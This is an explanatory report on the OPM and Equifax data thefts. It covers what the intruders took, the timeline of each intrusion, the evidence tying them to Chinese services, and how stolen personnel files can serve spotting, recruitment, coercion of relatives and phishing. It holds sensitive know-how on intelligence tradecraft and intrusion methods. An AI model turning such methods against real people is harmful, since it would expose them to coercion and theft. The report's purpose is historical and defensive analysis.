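# The OPM and Equifax data thefts, their use against personnel, and the risk to AI lab staff

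## Why would a spy service want files on millions of people?

In 2014 and 2015 hackers linked to China copied security clearance files covering 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. In 2017 hackers took identity data on about 145 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, and US prosecutors later charged Chinese army officers with the theft. Both were bulk data thefts, in which the thieves took records on a whole population before they knew which people would matter. Officials warned that China would use the records to expose, recruit and blackmail people, but skeptics doubted it. The same dispute now applies to the staff of AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

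The theft of the OPM files made sense to intelligence chiefs. In June 2015 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and added that American agencies would not have hesitated if given the same chance. *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, a Congressional Research Service report written that July, records the remark. How a service would use so many files is less obvious and depends on what they contain.

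### The clearance and the questionnaire

A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible to see classified information. To get access, the holder must also need the particular information for the job and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) describes three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), based on how much damage disclosure would do. Soldiers, civil servants and employees of private contractors need a clearance if their work involves classified material, with limited exceptions. A federal agency must sponsor each applicant.

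The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* reports that about 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019, down from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013, the year before the theft. Official clearance figures deserve some caution, because the Government Accountability Office's audit *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found 63 percent of 305 statistics from seven agencies inaccurate or incomplete. OPM had the files because it oversaw about 95 percent of the government's background investigations at the time of the theft, though the CIA investigated its own people. The files covered far more people than held clearances because they included past applicants, applicants for other positions of trust, and spouses.

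For the investigation, applicants fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86). It was 127 pages long in 2015, compared with eight for the form that low-risk employees complete, according to *OPM Data Breach* (Christensen, 2015). Applicants list ten years of jobs and home addresses, a reference at each school, their spouse's Social Security number, and their foreign contacts and travel. They also report debts, illegal drug use and, with some exceptions, psychological treatment over the past seven years. Lying on the form is a felony that carries up to five years in prison. To encourage candor, the Office of Personnel Management promises in the instructions to its *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016) that truthful answers in certain sections, including the one on drugs, will not be used as evidence in a later criminal case. It also describes the completed form as "a permanent document".

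The White House's *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information* (2005), the rules in force at the time of the theft, give the reasons for these questions. Someone deep in debt may break the law to get money. Relatives and friends abroad may divide an applicant's loyalties or give a foreign government a way to pressure them. Drug use can impair judgment and casts doubt on a person's willingness to follow rules. Some psychological conditions can also impair judgment or reliability, although the guidelines forbid officials to hold counseling alone against anyone. Hiding conduct that would damage a person's standing if exposed makes them vulnerable to blackmail.

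None of this disqualifies an applicant automatically. Officials consider the whole person, and an old debt that the applicant is paying off may matter little. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the current version, keeps the same thirteen areas of concern.

To find out who might be open to pressure, the government uses the SF-86 to record in one place what a hostile recruiter would otherwise spend months collecting. Investigators then interview relatives, coworkers and neighbors, pull court records and run credit checks. The background investigation file combines the SF-86 with their findings, and may also include tax returns and polygraph results.

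### What a credit bureau holds

The credit check draws on a credit bureau, a company that compiles and sells reports on people's borrowing. The reports usually include the size of loans, card limits, balances, late payments, debts in collection and public records such as bankruptcies, according to *What is a credit reporting company?* from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Lenders report electronically each month to at least one of the three large bureaus, according to St. Louis Fed's *Credit Bureaus* (2017). Equifax is one of the three. Lenders use the reports to decide "if they will loan you money" and at what rate, according to CFPB's *What is a credit report?*.

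Consumers generally do not choose to take part in the credit reporting system, according to the Congressional Research Service. A bureau therefore has records on many people who have never applied for a clearance, probably including any AI lab engineer with a credit card. These records are much thinner than an SF-86. They can show that someone has fallen behind on a mortgage, but not why, and they do not list relatives abroad. The Equifax thieves took mainly identity data, which is only part of what a bureau holds. Identity data are also useful for cross-indexing, the matching of records on the same person across several data sets, because a Social Security number that appears in two stolen collections links that person's records in both.

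### The Chinese services

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has its own intelligence units. Peter Mattis, an analyst of Chinese intelligence, described both as they stood in 2015 in War on the Rocks' *China’s New Intelligence War Against the United States*. He credited the PLA with most of China's known successes against the United States. It had one department for intercepting signals and hacking and another for human sources. He wrote that the MSS had done poorly. Its provincial departments and city bureaus handled most of the daily work, and their skills varied widely. Public cases are a skewed sample because they leave out operations that nobody caught.

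Many spy services post officers abroad under official cover, which means they pose as ordinary diplomats or officials. The MSS had rarely done this. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping severely restricted its operations from embassies, reportedly because the foreign ministry feared that a scandal would harm his economic reforms. MSS officers instead mostly approached foreigners inside China, posing as scholars, businesspeople or city officials.

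Thousands of Americans pass through a Chinese city, and a provincial bureau working this way has few means of telling which of them ever had access to anything secret. With the OPM files, it could look up their names. The most obvious reason to want millions of records rather than a few hundred is that a service cannot know in advance who will visit, or what job someone who filled in the form at 25 will hold at 40. Mattis thought the entries on former officials might be even more valuable than those on current ones, because former officials travel more freely and have fewer duties to report foreign contacts.

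### Four uses of a file

Recruiting people and coercing them are different uses of a stolen file, and some of the most valuable uses involve neither. Public debate tends to lump these uses together. Senator Ben Sasse wrote in 2015 that China might now have "the largest spy-recruiting database in history", and ten years later Biometric Update's *Pentagon’s background check overhaul drags into second decade* called such records a roadmap "for coercion or recruitment".

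Identification means working out that a person is an intelligence officer or holds valuable access. Suppose an American arrives at an embassy as a commercial attaché and tells new acquaintances about a career in retail. The host country's security service has a stolen copy of the attaché's old SF-86, which lists four years in a military intelligence unit, so it knows to follow the attaché and question the attaché's local friends. Identification is part of counterintelligence, the work of finding and defeating other states' spies and protecting one's own. Identification requires no contact with the attaché, who may never learn of it.

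Recruitment means persuading someone with access to work for a foreign service, through money, belief, grievance or friendship. In an invented example, a radar engineer's file shows heavy medical debts. An obscure consulting firm offers the engineer $3,000 for a short paper on industry trends, then a larger sum for less public information, though the engineer can refuse at any point.

A spy service can also use the files to threaten people instead of making them an offer. Suppose an analyst's form names an aunt in Chengdu. Police could visit the aunt, and a stranger could then tell the analyst that the aunt's safety depends on a favor. In War on the Rocks, Mattis describes a real case from 2012 that did not involve stolen files. Chinese authorities detained the wife of a Taiwanese intelligence official while she was visiting a friend in Shanghai, and forced her to write to her husband and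 beg him to come. He stayed in Taiwan, and she was still in prison three years later. Threatening relatives seems more effective here than threatening to expose embarrassing secrets, because the government already knows whatever an applicant confessed on an SF-86. A threat to tell a spouse or the neighbors would still have some force.

Phishing uses personal details to make a false message convincing. A cleared employee might get an email that appears to come from the college roommate named as a reference on the form, with photographs of a reunion attached. Opening the attachment lets the sender into the employee's computer. The spy service wants access to that computer and its network, so this method can work even on a loyal employee.

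### Where a file helps a recruiter

Officials and journalists talk most about using such files for recruitment, which is slow. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal, describes the recruitment cycle that the agency teaches its officers. Chinese practice may differ in the details, but any service has to carry out much the same tasks.

The first step is spotting, which means finding people who could supply what the service wants to know. A large set of files helps most here, because an officer can search it by employer, past posting or foreign relatives and have a list of names the same day.

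Next the officer assesses whether a candidate really has the access, and what might lead that person to cooperate. Files help here too, and financial trouble is a sensible thing to look for. Burkett cites a Defense Department study of Americans who spied, in which 47 percent of those active in the early decades after 1947 gave money as their motive, as did 74 percent of those exposed in the 1980s. But very few people in debt ever sell a secret, so a list of debtors doesn't show who would be willing to spy. An SF-86 also goes out of date. It won't include a promotion the applicant missed after filing it, and resentment over such a setback is among the motives Burkett describes.

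Developing a potential source takes months. The officer becomes an acquaintance, then a friend, does small favors and looks for common ground. A file may suggest an opening, such as a shared hometown or a relative who needs a visa, but an officer still has to build the relationship. AI may reduce that work. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that AI can conduct hundreds of these early conversations at once and leave the delicate judgments to human officers. If so, a long list of names is more useful than it was in 2015, when a service had to find an officer for each one. The paper describes what AI makes possible and does not report an actual operation.

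The recruiter then has to ask the person to spy. Richard Dearlove, a former head of British intelligence, said the request must come "in the right way, by the right person, at the right time". Old records are little help in deciding how to ask, who should do it, or when.

Once a person agrees, the officer has to handle the new source, which means training, meetings, assignments and much reassurance. The file is nearly useless at this stage. Nobody had to spot Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer short of money, who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to sell information once, for $50,000. By his own account, the KGB officer Victor Cherkashin made no threats and talked only about keeping Ames safe, and Ames then wrote out the names of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union.

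Coercion also usually works poorly during handling. Burkett writes that coerced agents tend to be angry and do just enough to escape punishment, and that CIA training discourages the method. But a service that wants only one document or password may not care whether the relationship deteriorates.

### From 2012 to 2020

The first traces of intruders in OPM's network date from 2012. In July 2014 the *New York Times* reported that Chinese hackers had gone after OPM's files on tens of thousands of applicants for top secret clearances. OPM disclosed the theft of personnel records on June 4, 2015, and later that month reported a separate intrusion into its background investigation databases. On July 9 it said the stolen investigation data covered 21.5 million people. Its director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned that month. Equifax announced its breach in September 2017. In 2019 President Trump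 moved responsibility for background investigations from OPM to the Defense Department. In February 2020 the Justice Department announced that four members of China's People's Liberation Army had been indicted for the Equifax theft.

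## What was taken from OPM, and by whom?

The most detailed public account of the theft is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report that the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year of interviews and document requests. OPM blacked out names, missed deadlines and handed over some key documents only after a subpoena in February 2016. The committee's Democrats refused to endorse the report, partly because they thought it blamed OPM for failures that its contractors shared. Their published objections focused much more on blame than on the order of events.

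### Two intruders

Hackers had access to OPM's network by July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), but investigators know almost nothing about what the hackers did for the next year and a half. On March 20, 2014, the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, US-CERT, told OPM that someone was sending data out of its network. OPM decided to watch the intruder before acting, hoping to learn what they were after.

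The intruder was after the background investigation files, and during those weeks copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held them. A witness who had worked on the response told the committee that such documents might contain account names, machine names and network addresses. The intruder then installed keystroke-recording software on the computers of several database administrators. At that point OPM decided not to wait any longer, as Krebs on Security (2016) recounted from the report, and on May 27 it carried out a plan, which staff called "the Big Bang", to remove the intruder.

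While OPM was watching the first hacker, it missed a second, who logged in on May 7 as an employee of KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that carried out background investigations. This hacker installed malware and created a backdoor, a hidden way into the network. How the hacker got KeyPoint's credentials is still unclear. An official timeline from July 2015, which the trade publication FCW obtained for *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015), lists the method as "unknown".

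By June 23 the second intruder had reached the mainframe that stored the background investigation files. Copying began on July 3 and continued into August. In October the intruder moved from OPM's network to an Interior Department data center that held OPM's personnel records, and on December 15 copied the records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. The intruder seems to have taken the fingerprints last, on or around March 26, 2015.

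OPM knew none of this at the time. In July 2014, while the copying was under way, it confirmed press reports of the earlier break-in but said that no personally identifiable information had left the network. That wasn't quite right even about the earlier break-in, in which the intruder took the names and partial Social Security numbers of some contractors.

A contractor on OPM's security team discovered the intrusion on April 15, 2015, after noticing traffic to opmsecurity.org, a domain that looked like OPM's but wasn't. The malware on OPM's servers was disguised as part of McAfee antivirus software, which OPM didn't use. OPM then installed a detection tool from the security company Cylance at 13,000 points on its network. Cylance's president told Dark Reading (2016) that the tool found more than 2,000 pieces of malware. By April 24, OPM believed the hackers were gone. A former Homeland Security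 official who saw the official timeline told FCW that this seemed rather quick, since it is easier to be sure that malware is gone than that the hackers are.

OPM announced "two separate but related" incidents, which causes some confusion because there were also two intruders. The incidents were the thefts of personnel records and background investigation files, and the second intruder carried out both. The first intruder, whom OPM expelled in May 2014, took manuals and was not part of either incident.

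### What would have stopped it

The committee put most weight on two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as an identity card in a reader. At the time, 99 percent of OPM's users needed only a password, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). A stolen KeyPoint password would have been much less useful if the thief had also needed a KeyPoint employee's card. The committee argued that OPM could have significantly delayed or limited the theft by requiring cards as soon as it learned of the first intruder, about seven weeks before the second logged in.

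Requiring a card to log in does little to stop a hacker who is already inside and has a backdoor. OPM introduced two-factor authentication in January 2015 and, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, unknowingly cut off part of the hackers' control by doing so. But the hackers still took the fingerprint data two months later.

Encryption would probably have helped less than critics assumed. Many of OPM's systems were too old to support it. Andy Ozment, a Homeland Security official, told Congress that encryption would not have protected the files in this case, because an intruder with a valid user's credentials can read whatever that user can.

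Some of the failures were more basic. Motherboard reported that OPM's inspector general had found the agency had no complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices, so OPM could not easily tell what it had to defend. OPM also ran some systems without a valid security authorization, which the inspector general called "alarming" in 2014. Its cybersecurity budget was $7 million in fiscal 2015, according to spending tables in the House Oversight Committee's report. That was the smallest of the 24 agencies listed, below the $10 million spent by the Small Business Administration, which had far less to attract foreign spies.

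Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out in reply that nobody else, including the intelligence agencies, had detected the hackers either, and that OPM's newly deployed tools finally caught them. The hackers had also been breaking into OPM's contractors. In August 2014 the investigations company USIS disclosed a breach affecting at least 25,000 government workers, and KeyPoint disclosed one affecting more than 40,000 that December. Better security at OPM alone would still have left some of the same kinds of records with contractors whose security was weaker.

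### Why nobody can measure the full loss

A network log records which machines connected, when, and how much data moved between them. OPM began logging traffic in and out of its main background investigation system only in March 2014, after it learned of the first intruder. Nextgov reported that there are no logs to review for about 17 months after July 2012.

The published totals therefore include only what investigators could establish. They are good evidence that the second intruder took at least that much, but they don't rule out that someone copied other files in 2012 or 2013. The committee concluded that the country would never know with complete certainty what the attackers had removed.

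A source in US intelligence asked Brian Krebs, the security journalist who runs Krebs on Security, whether intruders who could copy clearance records unnoticed for months could also have changed some, granting clearances to people already working for them. Krebs had not heard a good answer. No public evidence suggests that this happened. A forged clearance would also have to survive checks by the agency that employed its holder, and copying records is much safer than changing them for a thief trying to stay hidden.

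### How many people?

According to the *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, OPM's information page for victims, the stolen background investigation records contained the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation. The other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses or live-in partners.

The personnel theft affected 4.2 million people, and the background-investigation theft affected 21.5 million. About 3.6 million people were in both sets, so the total was 22.1 million people, of whom roughly 600,000 had only their personnel records stolen. Some early reports gave the number of records as 25.7 million, which counts the people in both sets twice.

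OPM first said that the thieves had taken the fingerprints of 1.1 million people. In September 2015 it raised the figure to 5.6 million. *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (Schumach, 2015) explains that officials checking the stolen data had found archived fingerprint records that nobody had analyzed. The total of 21.5 million people stayed the same because it already included them.

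These totals leave out most of the relatives, friends and references whom applicants named. OPM counted and notified people whose Social Security numbers were in the files, and the forms asked for those numbers only for applicants and some spouses and partners. A sister in Ohio or a business contact in Shanghai would usually appear with just a name and an address. OPM reasoned that such details are often public and carry less risk of identity theft, which is sensible as far as fraud goes. But a spy service could also learn from the files that the contact in Shanghai knows a particular American official, which no public directory lists. The files must describe well over 21.5 million people, though nobody has published an estimate.

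### What the files held

The stolen background records included completed SF-86s, which contain applicants' personal histories. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said his own SF-86 listed contact information for the foreigners he knew well. Some records also included investigators' interview notes. These may reveal more than the form, because they can include what a neighbor or former boss said about the applicant.

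Some of the 19.7 million applicants had less detailed files because they filled in shorter forms for jobs with little or no access to secrets. OPM says that anyone it investigated in 2000 or later was very likely affected, and that earlier applicants may have been. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's chairman, said the theft affected people who had applied for federal jobs in the mid-1980s, including some who were never hired.

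The thieves also got the usernames and passwords that applicants used to fill in their forms online. This mainly endangered people who used the same password elsewhere, and changing the password fixed it.

People can't change their fingerprints after a theft. Federal experts thought in 2015 that the ability to misuse the prints was limited, but Schumach conceded that this could change as technology improved. The worry was that a print taken at a border could expose an intelligence officer traveling under a false name, by matching a file under the officer's real name. MPR News' *OPM now says more than 5 million fingerprints were stolen in cyberattack* (2015) reported that officials had seen no sign of such use by that September.

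OPM found no evidence that the hackers had reached its separate systems for health, payroll and retirement records, or the government's job application site. So a file might mention that an applicant had seen a psychiatrist, but would not contain the psychiatrist's records.

OPM did not hold the CIA's own background investigations, which were the largest deliberate gap in its files. This spared CIA officers the worst of the exposure, although an officer's absence from the files can itself be a clue that they work for the CIA.

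### The evidence against China

Investigators attributed the intrusion in two steps. They first matched the hackers' tools and habits to groups that security companies already tracked, then relied on earlier research connecting those groups to the Chinese state. A group here is a label for a recurring pattern of malware, servers and methods, and it may correspond to one office or to several teams that share equipment.

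The committee's staff judged that the first intruder was probably Axiom and the second probably Deep Panda. They based this on the malware and on similarities to other attacks that researchers had publicly tied to the two groups, according to Federal News Network. The main evidence for Axiom was malware called Hikit. The Register (2016) reported that no other group used Hikit, which would make it fairly strong evidence. The second intruder's tools included PlugX and Sakula, which both let an operator control an infected computer remotely. PlugX alone is weaker evidence, since more than one Chinese-speaking group had used it, including against Tibetan and Hong Kong activists.

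The hackers' web domains also offered some evidence of who they were. Whoever registered opmsecurity.org in April 2014 gave the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's civilian identity. The hackers also used the name Tony Stark, who is Iron Man. Analysts had seen superhero names in other operations that they linked to China. An imitator could easily copy this habit, so the names are useful mostly for linking one domain to another. The hackers used at least two more domains, opmlearning.org and one that resembled a Washington news site, to control their malware.

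OPM had said that the two intruders were unrelated. The committee thought the attacks were "likely connected and possibly coordinated" because both intruders wanted the same files, used similar methods and struck at about the same time. The manuals the first intruder stole would certainly have helped the second. But no public document shows that the first passed them on, and two Chinese teams could have separately gone after such an obvious target.

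Other suspected links are even less certain. Some researchers also blamed Deep Panda for stealing records from Anthem, a large American health insurer, which would mean the same group had both medical insurance data and clearance files. But Dark Reading wrote that the committee's report attributed the Anthem theft to a different group.

When Chaffetz presented the report, he would say only that the hack had come from overseas, although security companies had linked both groups involved to China. The Obama administration did not formally accuse any country either. Officials were more definite in private. Investigators told Reuters in 2015 that their main suspect was a team connected to the MSS, as IAPP noted at the time, and the security company CrowdStrike also blamed some part of the Chinese government.

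Later accounts commonly name the Jiangsu State Security Department, a provincial branch of the MSS. The public case for this rests largely on shared malware. In October 2018 the Justice Department charged two Jiangsu officers, along with hackers and company insiders who allegedly worked for them, over the theft of aircraft engine technology, and said that Sakula was among their tools. This makes Jiangsu a good candidate but doesn't prove it was responsible, because several teams can use the same malware if they have the same supplier.

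In 2017 the FBI arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese citizen, at Los Angeles airport when he flew in for a conference, on charges of providing the Sakula malware to hackers. Yu pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking. In February 2019 a judge sentenced him to the 18 months he had already spent in detention and ordered him to pay $1.1 million to companies that the malware had hit. By the end of that year he was teaching at a commercial school in Shanghai. US prosecutors have not publicly charged anyone with stealing the OPM files.

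The Chinese government has always denied responsibility for the theft. In December 2015 its news agency, Xinhua, called it an ordinary crime, not a state operation. Chinese authorities had reportedly arrested a few hackers over it shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, but China did not publish their names or any evidence against them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were involved. An ordinary crime also seems less likely because criminals usually sell the Social Security numbers they steal, and much of the OPM data has never publicly resurfaced, according to a release from Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Norton, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Give Lifetime Protections to Federal Workers* (2026).

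A Chinese state operation is by far the best explanation for the public evidence. The case for the MSS is reasonable but relies on anonymous officials, and the case for its Jiangsu branch is weaker. American agencies may well have better evidence that they have kept secret.

### Why officials called it ordinary espionage

James Clapper said that American agencies would have done the same, and other intelligence officials also called the files a fair target. They were drawing on a distinction that the United States had pressed on China for years, between spying on a government to learn about its people and plans and stealing trade secrets to help one's own companies. Nearly every state does the first. The agreement on hacking that Xi and President Obama made in September 2015 covered only the theft of commercial secrets, so it did not apply to clearance files.

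This helps explain why the American response was muted. Michael Daniel, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, said the lack of a public accusation did not mean the government was doing nothing, Security Affairs reported. A formal protest would have been awkward for a country that collected similar information whenever it could. Prosecutors would also have had to decide how much to reveal about the way they had identified the hackers.

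Clapper called the theft ordinary by the rules of espionage, which says little about the damage it did. Comey called it "a very big deal" for counterintelligence, and the committee's staff thought its value to a foreign state could not be overstated. Both views are compatible with Clapper's, because a government can accept that its rivals will try to steal such files and still be badly hurt when they succeed. That is a reason to put more effort into guarding the files than into protesting their theft.

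### What the victims got

The government treated the victims mainly as people at risk of fraud. OPM's first contract, worth about $20 million, paid for credit monitoring for the 4.2 million people in the personnel theft. In September 2015 the government bought three years of services for the other 21.5 million, with up to $1 million of identity theft insurance each. Congress later raised this to at least ten years and $5 million. According to Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026), the services also include help restoring a stolen identity, and OPM signed two further contracts for them, worth $340 million and up to $416 million.

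Few people have claimed on the insurance. OPM cited "the very low level of claims in recent years" when it decided not to extend the program, and the Government Accountability Office has called the level of insurance "likely unnecessary". In 2022 the government agreed to settle a class action by making $63 million available to people who could show that the breach had cost them money. When a judge closed the case in 2024, just over 5,000 people had received a total of $4.8 million, less than $1,000 each on average. The remaining $58.2 million went back to the Treasury.

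If a spy service took the files and kept them, we would expect few insurance claims. The low number doesn't show that the victims are safe, because credit monitoring and insurance weren't designed to detect espionage. Credit monitoring alerts victims when someone opens a loan in their name, but not when an intelligence officer in Nanjing looks up their foreign relatives. Insurers also don't pay out when an intelligence officer approaches a victim at a conference.

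The coverage began to run out in late 2025, ten years after the first people enrolled, and OPM planned to end the program on September 30, 2026. The company that ran it sent former members half-price offers with "you're unprotected" in the subject line. In August 2026 Senator Mark Warner and Delegate Eleanor Holmes Norton proposed making the coverage lifelong. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Reducing the Effects of the Cyberattack on OPM Victims Enduring Response* (2026), went to committee the day Warner introduced it. Similar bills in earlier years had all failed.

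Part of the bill comes closer to addressing the intelligence problem. It would let agencies reimburse employees and contractors for services that remove their personal details from the internet, according to *Lawmakers propose giving 2015 OPM breach victims identity protection for life* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That would make it harder to update a stolen file with a person's current address or job, but it wouldn't change the information the thieves already have.

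## What was taken from Equifax, and how strong is the case against the PLA?

Investigators know much more about what was stolen from Equifax than about what was stolen from OPM. The hackers did not erase the logs on Equifax's servers, so the company could rerun the hackers' database searches on a separate system and see what data they returned. *Data Protection* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reconstructs the intrusion from interviews with Equifax and documents from the company and its security consultant.

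### Seventy-six days

Equifax ran a website where people could dispute errors in their credit reports. The site used Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. On March 7, 2017, Struts' developers announced a flaw in some versions that let outsiders run commands on a server, and US-CERT issued a warning the next day. Equifax forwarded the warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, and the people who should have fixed the dispute site never got it. A week later the company scanned its network for the flaw but missed the site.

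Unknown intruders had already got into the dispute site on March 10 and checked that they could run commands, but they took nothing. GAO treats this as a separate incident, and nobody has publicly identified the intruders.

The theft began on May 13. The hackers entered through the same flaw and installed web shells, which are scripts that let an outsider control a server through its website. They spent several weeks learning how Equifax arranged its data, listing the columns in its tables and sampling a few records. They also found usernames and passwords that Equifax had stored without encryption, and used them to get from the three databases behind the dispute site into 48 unrelated ones. Equifax had not separated its databases from one another or limited how often a user could search them. The hackers ran about 9,000 queries, some of which returned personal data.

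The attackers sent their commands through encrypted connections that Equifax already used, so the traffic looked ordinary. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but it needed a valid digital certificate, and the certificate had expired. GAO reports that it expired about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts the lapse at 19 months. Either way, the device inspected no encrypted traffic during the theft.

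On July 29 an administrator renewed the certificate and then noticed suspicious commands. Equifax blocked several internet addresses and took the site offline the next day. The hackers had been inside the network for about 76 days.

Equifax told the FBI on August 2 but did not tell the public until September 7, 40 days after the discovery. It needed some of that time to work out whose data the hackers had taken, because many of the stolen records were incomplete. The delay is harder to defend where British data was involved. According to the *Final Notice* (2023), a penalty decision by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Equifax knew by August 29 that the hackers might have reached British data. It told its British subsidiary about five minutes before the public announcement.

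### Identity data or credit histories?

According to the FCA, Equifax holds information on people's salaries, property and political affiliations as well as their credit histories. The hackers took far less. In May 2018 Equifax gave Congress a list of the stolen fields, which it also published in its *Form 8-K* (2018), a filing with the US securities regulator.

| Stolen field | Americans affected (approximate) |
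|---|---|
| Names and birth dates | 146.6 million each |
| Social Security numbers | 145.5 million |
| Addresses | 99 million |
| Gender | 27.3 million |
| Phone numbers | 20.3 million |
| Driver's license numbers, some of them partial | 17.6 million |
| Email addresses | 1.8 million |
| Payment cards (number and expiry date) | 209,000 |
| Taxpayer IDs held in a separate field | 97,500 |
| State that issued the driver's license | 27,000 |

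The hackers also took documents that about 182,000 people had uploaded to the dispute site. These included utility bills, 38,000 images of driver's licenses, 3,200 of passports or passport cards, and a smaller number of other documents such as military IDs.

None of the fields in the table shows whether someone is in debt. That does not prove the hackers took no debt records, because investigators compiled the table largely to decide whom Equifax had to notify, and they may have left out other columns. Equifax also said its forensic experts had found no evidence that the hackers reached its core credit reporting databases, or those on employment and income. This is better evidence, although it comes from a company with an obvious interest in limiting the damage. US prosecutors, who had every reason to describe the theft at its worst, listed identity data and card numbers but no credit histories.

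So the common claim that the theft showed China which Americans were in debt is mostly wrong. The uploaded documents are a partial exception, since someone contesting an unpaid bill might have sent in the bill. But only about one victim in 800 had uploaded anything, and a disputed debt is sometimes a mistake in the records.

Identity data can also help a thief get financial data elsewhere. Krebs on Security (2020) gives an example from October 2017, when a different Equifax website revealed the full salary history of many Americans to anyone who had their Social Security number and date of birth. The hackers had both for most of their victims, but prosecutors have not alleged that they used them to commit this further theft.

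### Why the totals differ

Equifax (2017) first put the number of Americans affected at 143 million. In October 2017 it added 2.5 million, for a total of 145.5 million, because a query it thought had returned nothing had in fact worked. In March 2018 it identified another 2.4 million people from whom the hackers had taken names and partial driver's license details but not Social Security numbers.

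These add up to 147.9 million, the figure the FCA uses. The House committee rounded it to 148 million. The sum is probably a little too high. Equifax officials told GAO that some of the 2.4 million were already in the earlier total, but had not worked out how many by August 2018. Prosecutors used 145 million, close to the number of people whose Social Security numbers the hackers took.

The figures for Britain vary much more. Prosecutors wrote of nearly a million victims in Britain and Canada together, while the FCA counted 13.8 million in Britain and 19,000 in Canada. The hackers got only a name and a date of birth for 12.3 million of the British victims. Equifax had said that nearly 700,000 Britons lost sensitive data and that another 14.5 million exposed records posed no risk, according to the BBC's *Equifax fined by ICO over data breach that hit Britons*, on a 2018 fine by Britain's data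 protection regulator. The British records were in Georgia because Equifax's British subsidiary had sent them to its parent for processing. The subsidiary wrongly believed that the parent had since deleted them.

### Four officers and nine charges

On January 28, 2020, a federal grand jury in Atlanta indicted Wu Zhiyong, Wang Qian, Xu Ke and Liu Lei, whom prosecutors described as members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute living in Beijing. The Justice Department unsealed the charges on February 10.

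The indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong* (2020), has nine counts. Three are for conspiracy, one each for computer fraud, economic espionage and wire fraud. Two are for breaking into Equifax's computers and damaging them, and one is for economic espionage. The last three are for wire fraud, each based on a database command that the hackers sent from a server in Switzerland in early July 2017, using stolen passwords.

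The economic espionage charge concerns the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors argued that Equifax's trade secrets were its collection of personal data and the design of the databases that held it. They listed only China and the PLA as beneficiaries, and did not name any Chinese company that wanted to copy Equifax's business. The theft of identity data on half a country looks much more like the OPM theft than like commercial espionage, such as stealing a jet engine design.

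The OPM theft led to no charges, but the Equifax theft did. William Barr, then attorney general, said in *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members* that the United States does not normally prosecute foreign soldiers for intelligence work. It had made exceptions for commercial theft, bank robbery and interference in elections, and Barr added the indiscriminate theft of civilians' data. That reasoning fits with how intelligence officials had treated the OPM files, as a fair target, though Barr also cited OPM as an example of China's "voracious appetite" for Americans' data.

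The hackers tried to hide their location by using about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries, but most of the 9,000 queries came from two internet addresses in China that connected directly to Equifax's network. On June 16, someone using another internet address in China copied a malicious file to a server in Taiwan, and a web shell with essentially the same contents then appeared on Equifax's network.

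The evidence against the four officers is uneven. Prosecutors say that Wang repeatedly used the address behind the June 16 file and ran database commands from a second address in China from July 20 to 22. They say Xu explored the dispute site from a third address on July 7 and 9. Liu allegedly opened a web shell through a server in Singapore on July 30, the day Equifax took the site offline. Prosecutors don't tie Wu, the first defendant named in the case title, to any particular act.

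### How much an untested indictment proves

A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side and can indict on probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the accused committed a crime. To convict, a trial jury must find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, after the defense has had a chance to challenge the evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the case, *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, includes the usual reminder that the charges are allegations and the defendants are presumed innocent.

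David Bowdich, the FBI's deputy director, conceded that the bureau could not arrest the four, "not today, anyway". Prosecutors therefore had little reason to expect that they would ever have to prove the charges in court.

The public evidence is weakest in linking the internet addresses to the people charged. An address can identify the computer that sent a command, but a hacker in another country could rent or break into a computer in China. GAO cautions that tracing an attacker's address often produces misleading information. Prosecutors did not explain how they knew that Wang was using a particular computer, or that the four belonged to the 54th Research Institute. They attached photographs of Wu, Wang and Xu, so they must have had sources besides Equifax's logs. Barr said the investigation took two years and used evidence from other countries. Investigators may have kept the best evidence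 secret to protect how they obtained it.

The indictment still deserves some weight because it contains specific dates, filenames and commands, many of which Equifax could check against its own logs. Another country could have staged the theft from Chinese computers only by keeping up the deception for eleven weeks and then fooling investigators for two years. The public evidence makes a good case that the hackers worked from China. The case that they were these four officers is much weaker, and accepting it means trusting that the Justice Department has evidence it hasn't shown. Even so, the US government has never offered this much in public about the OPM theft.

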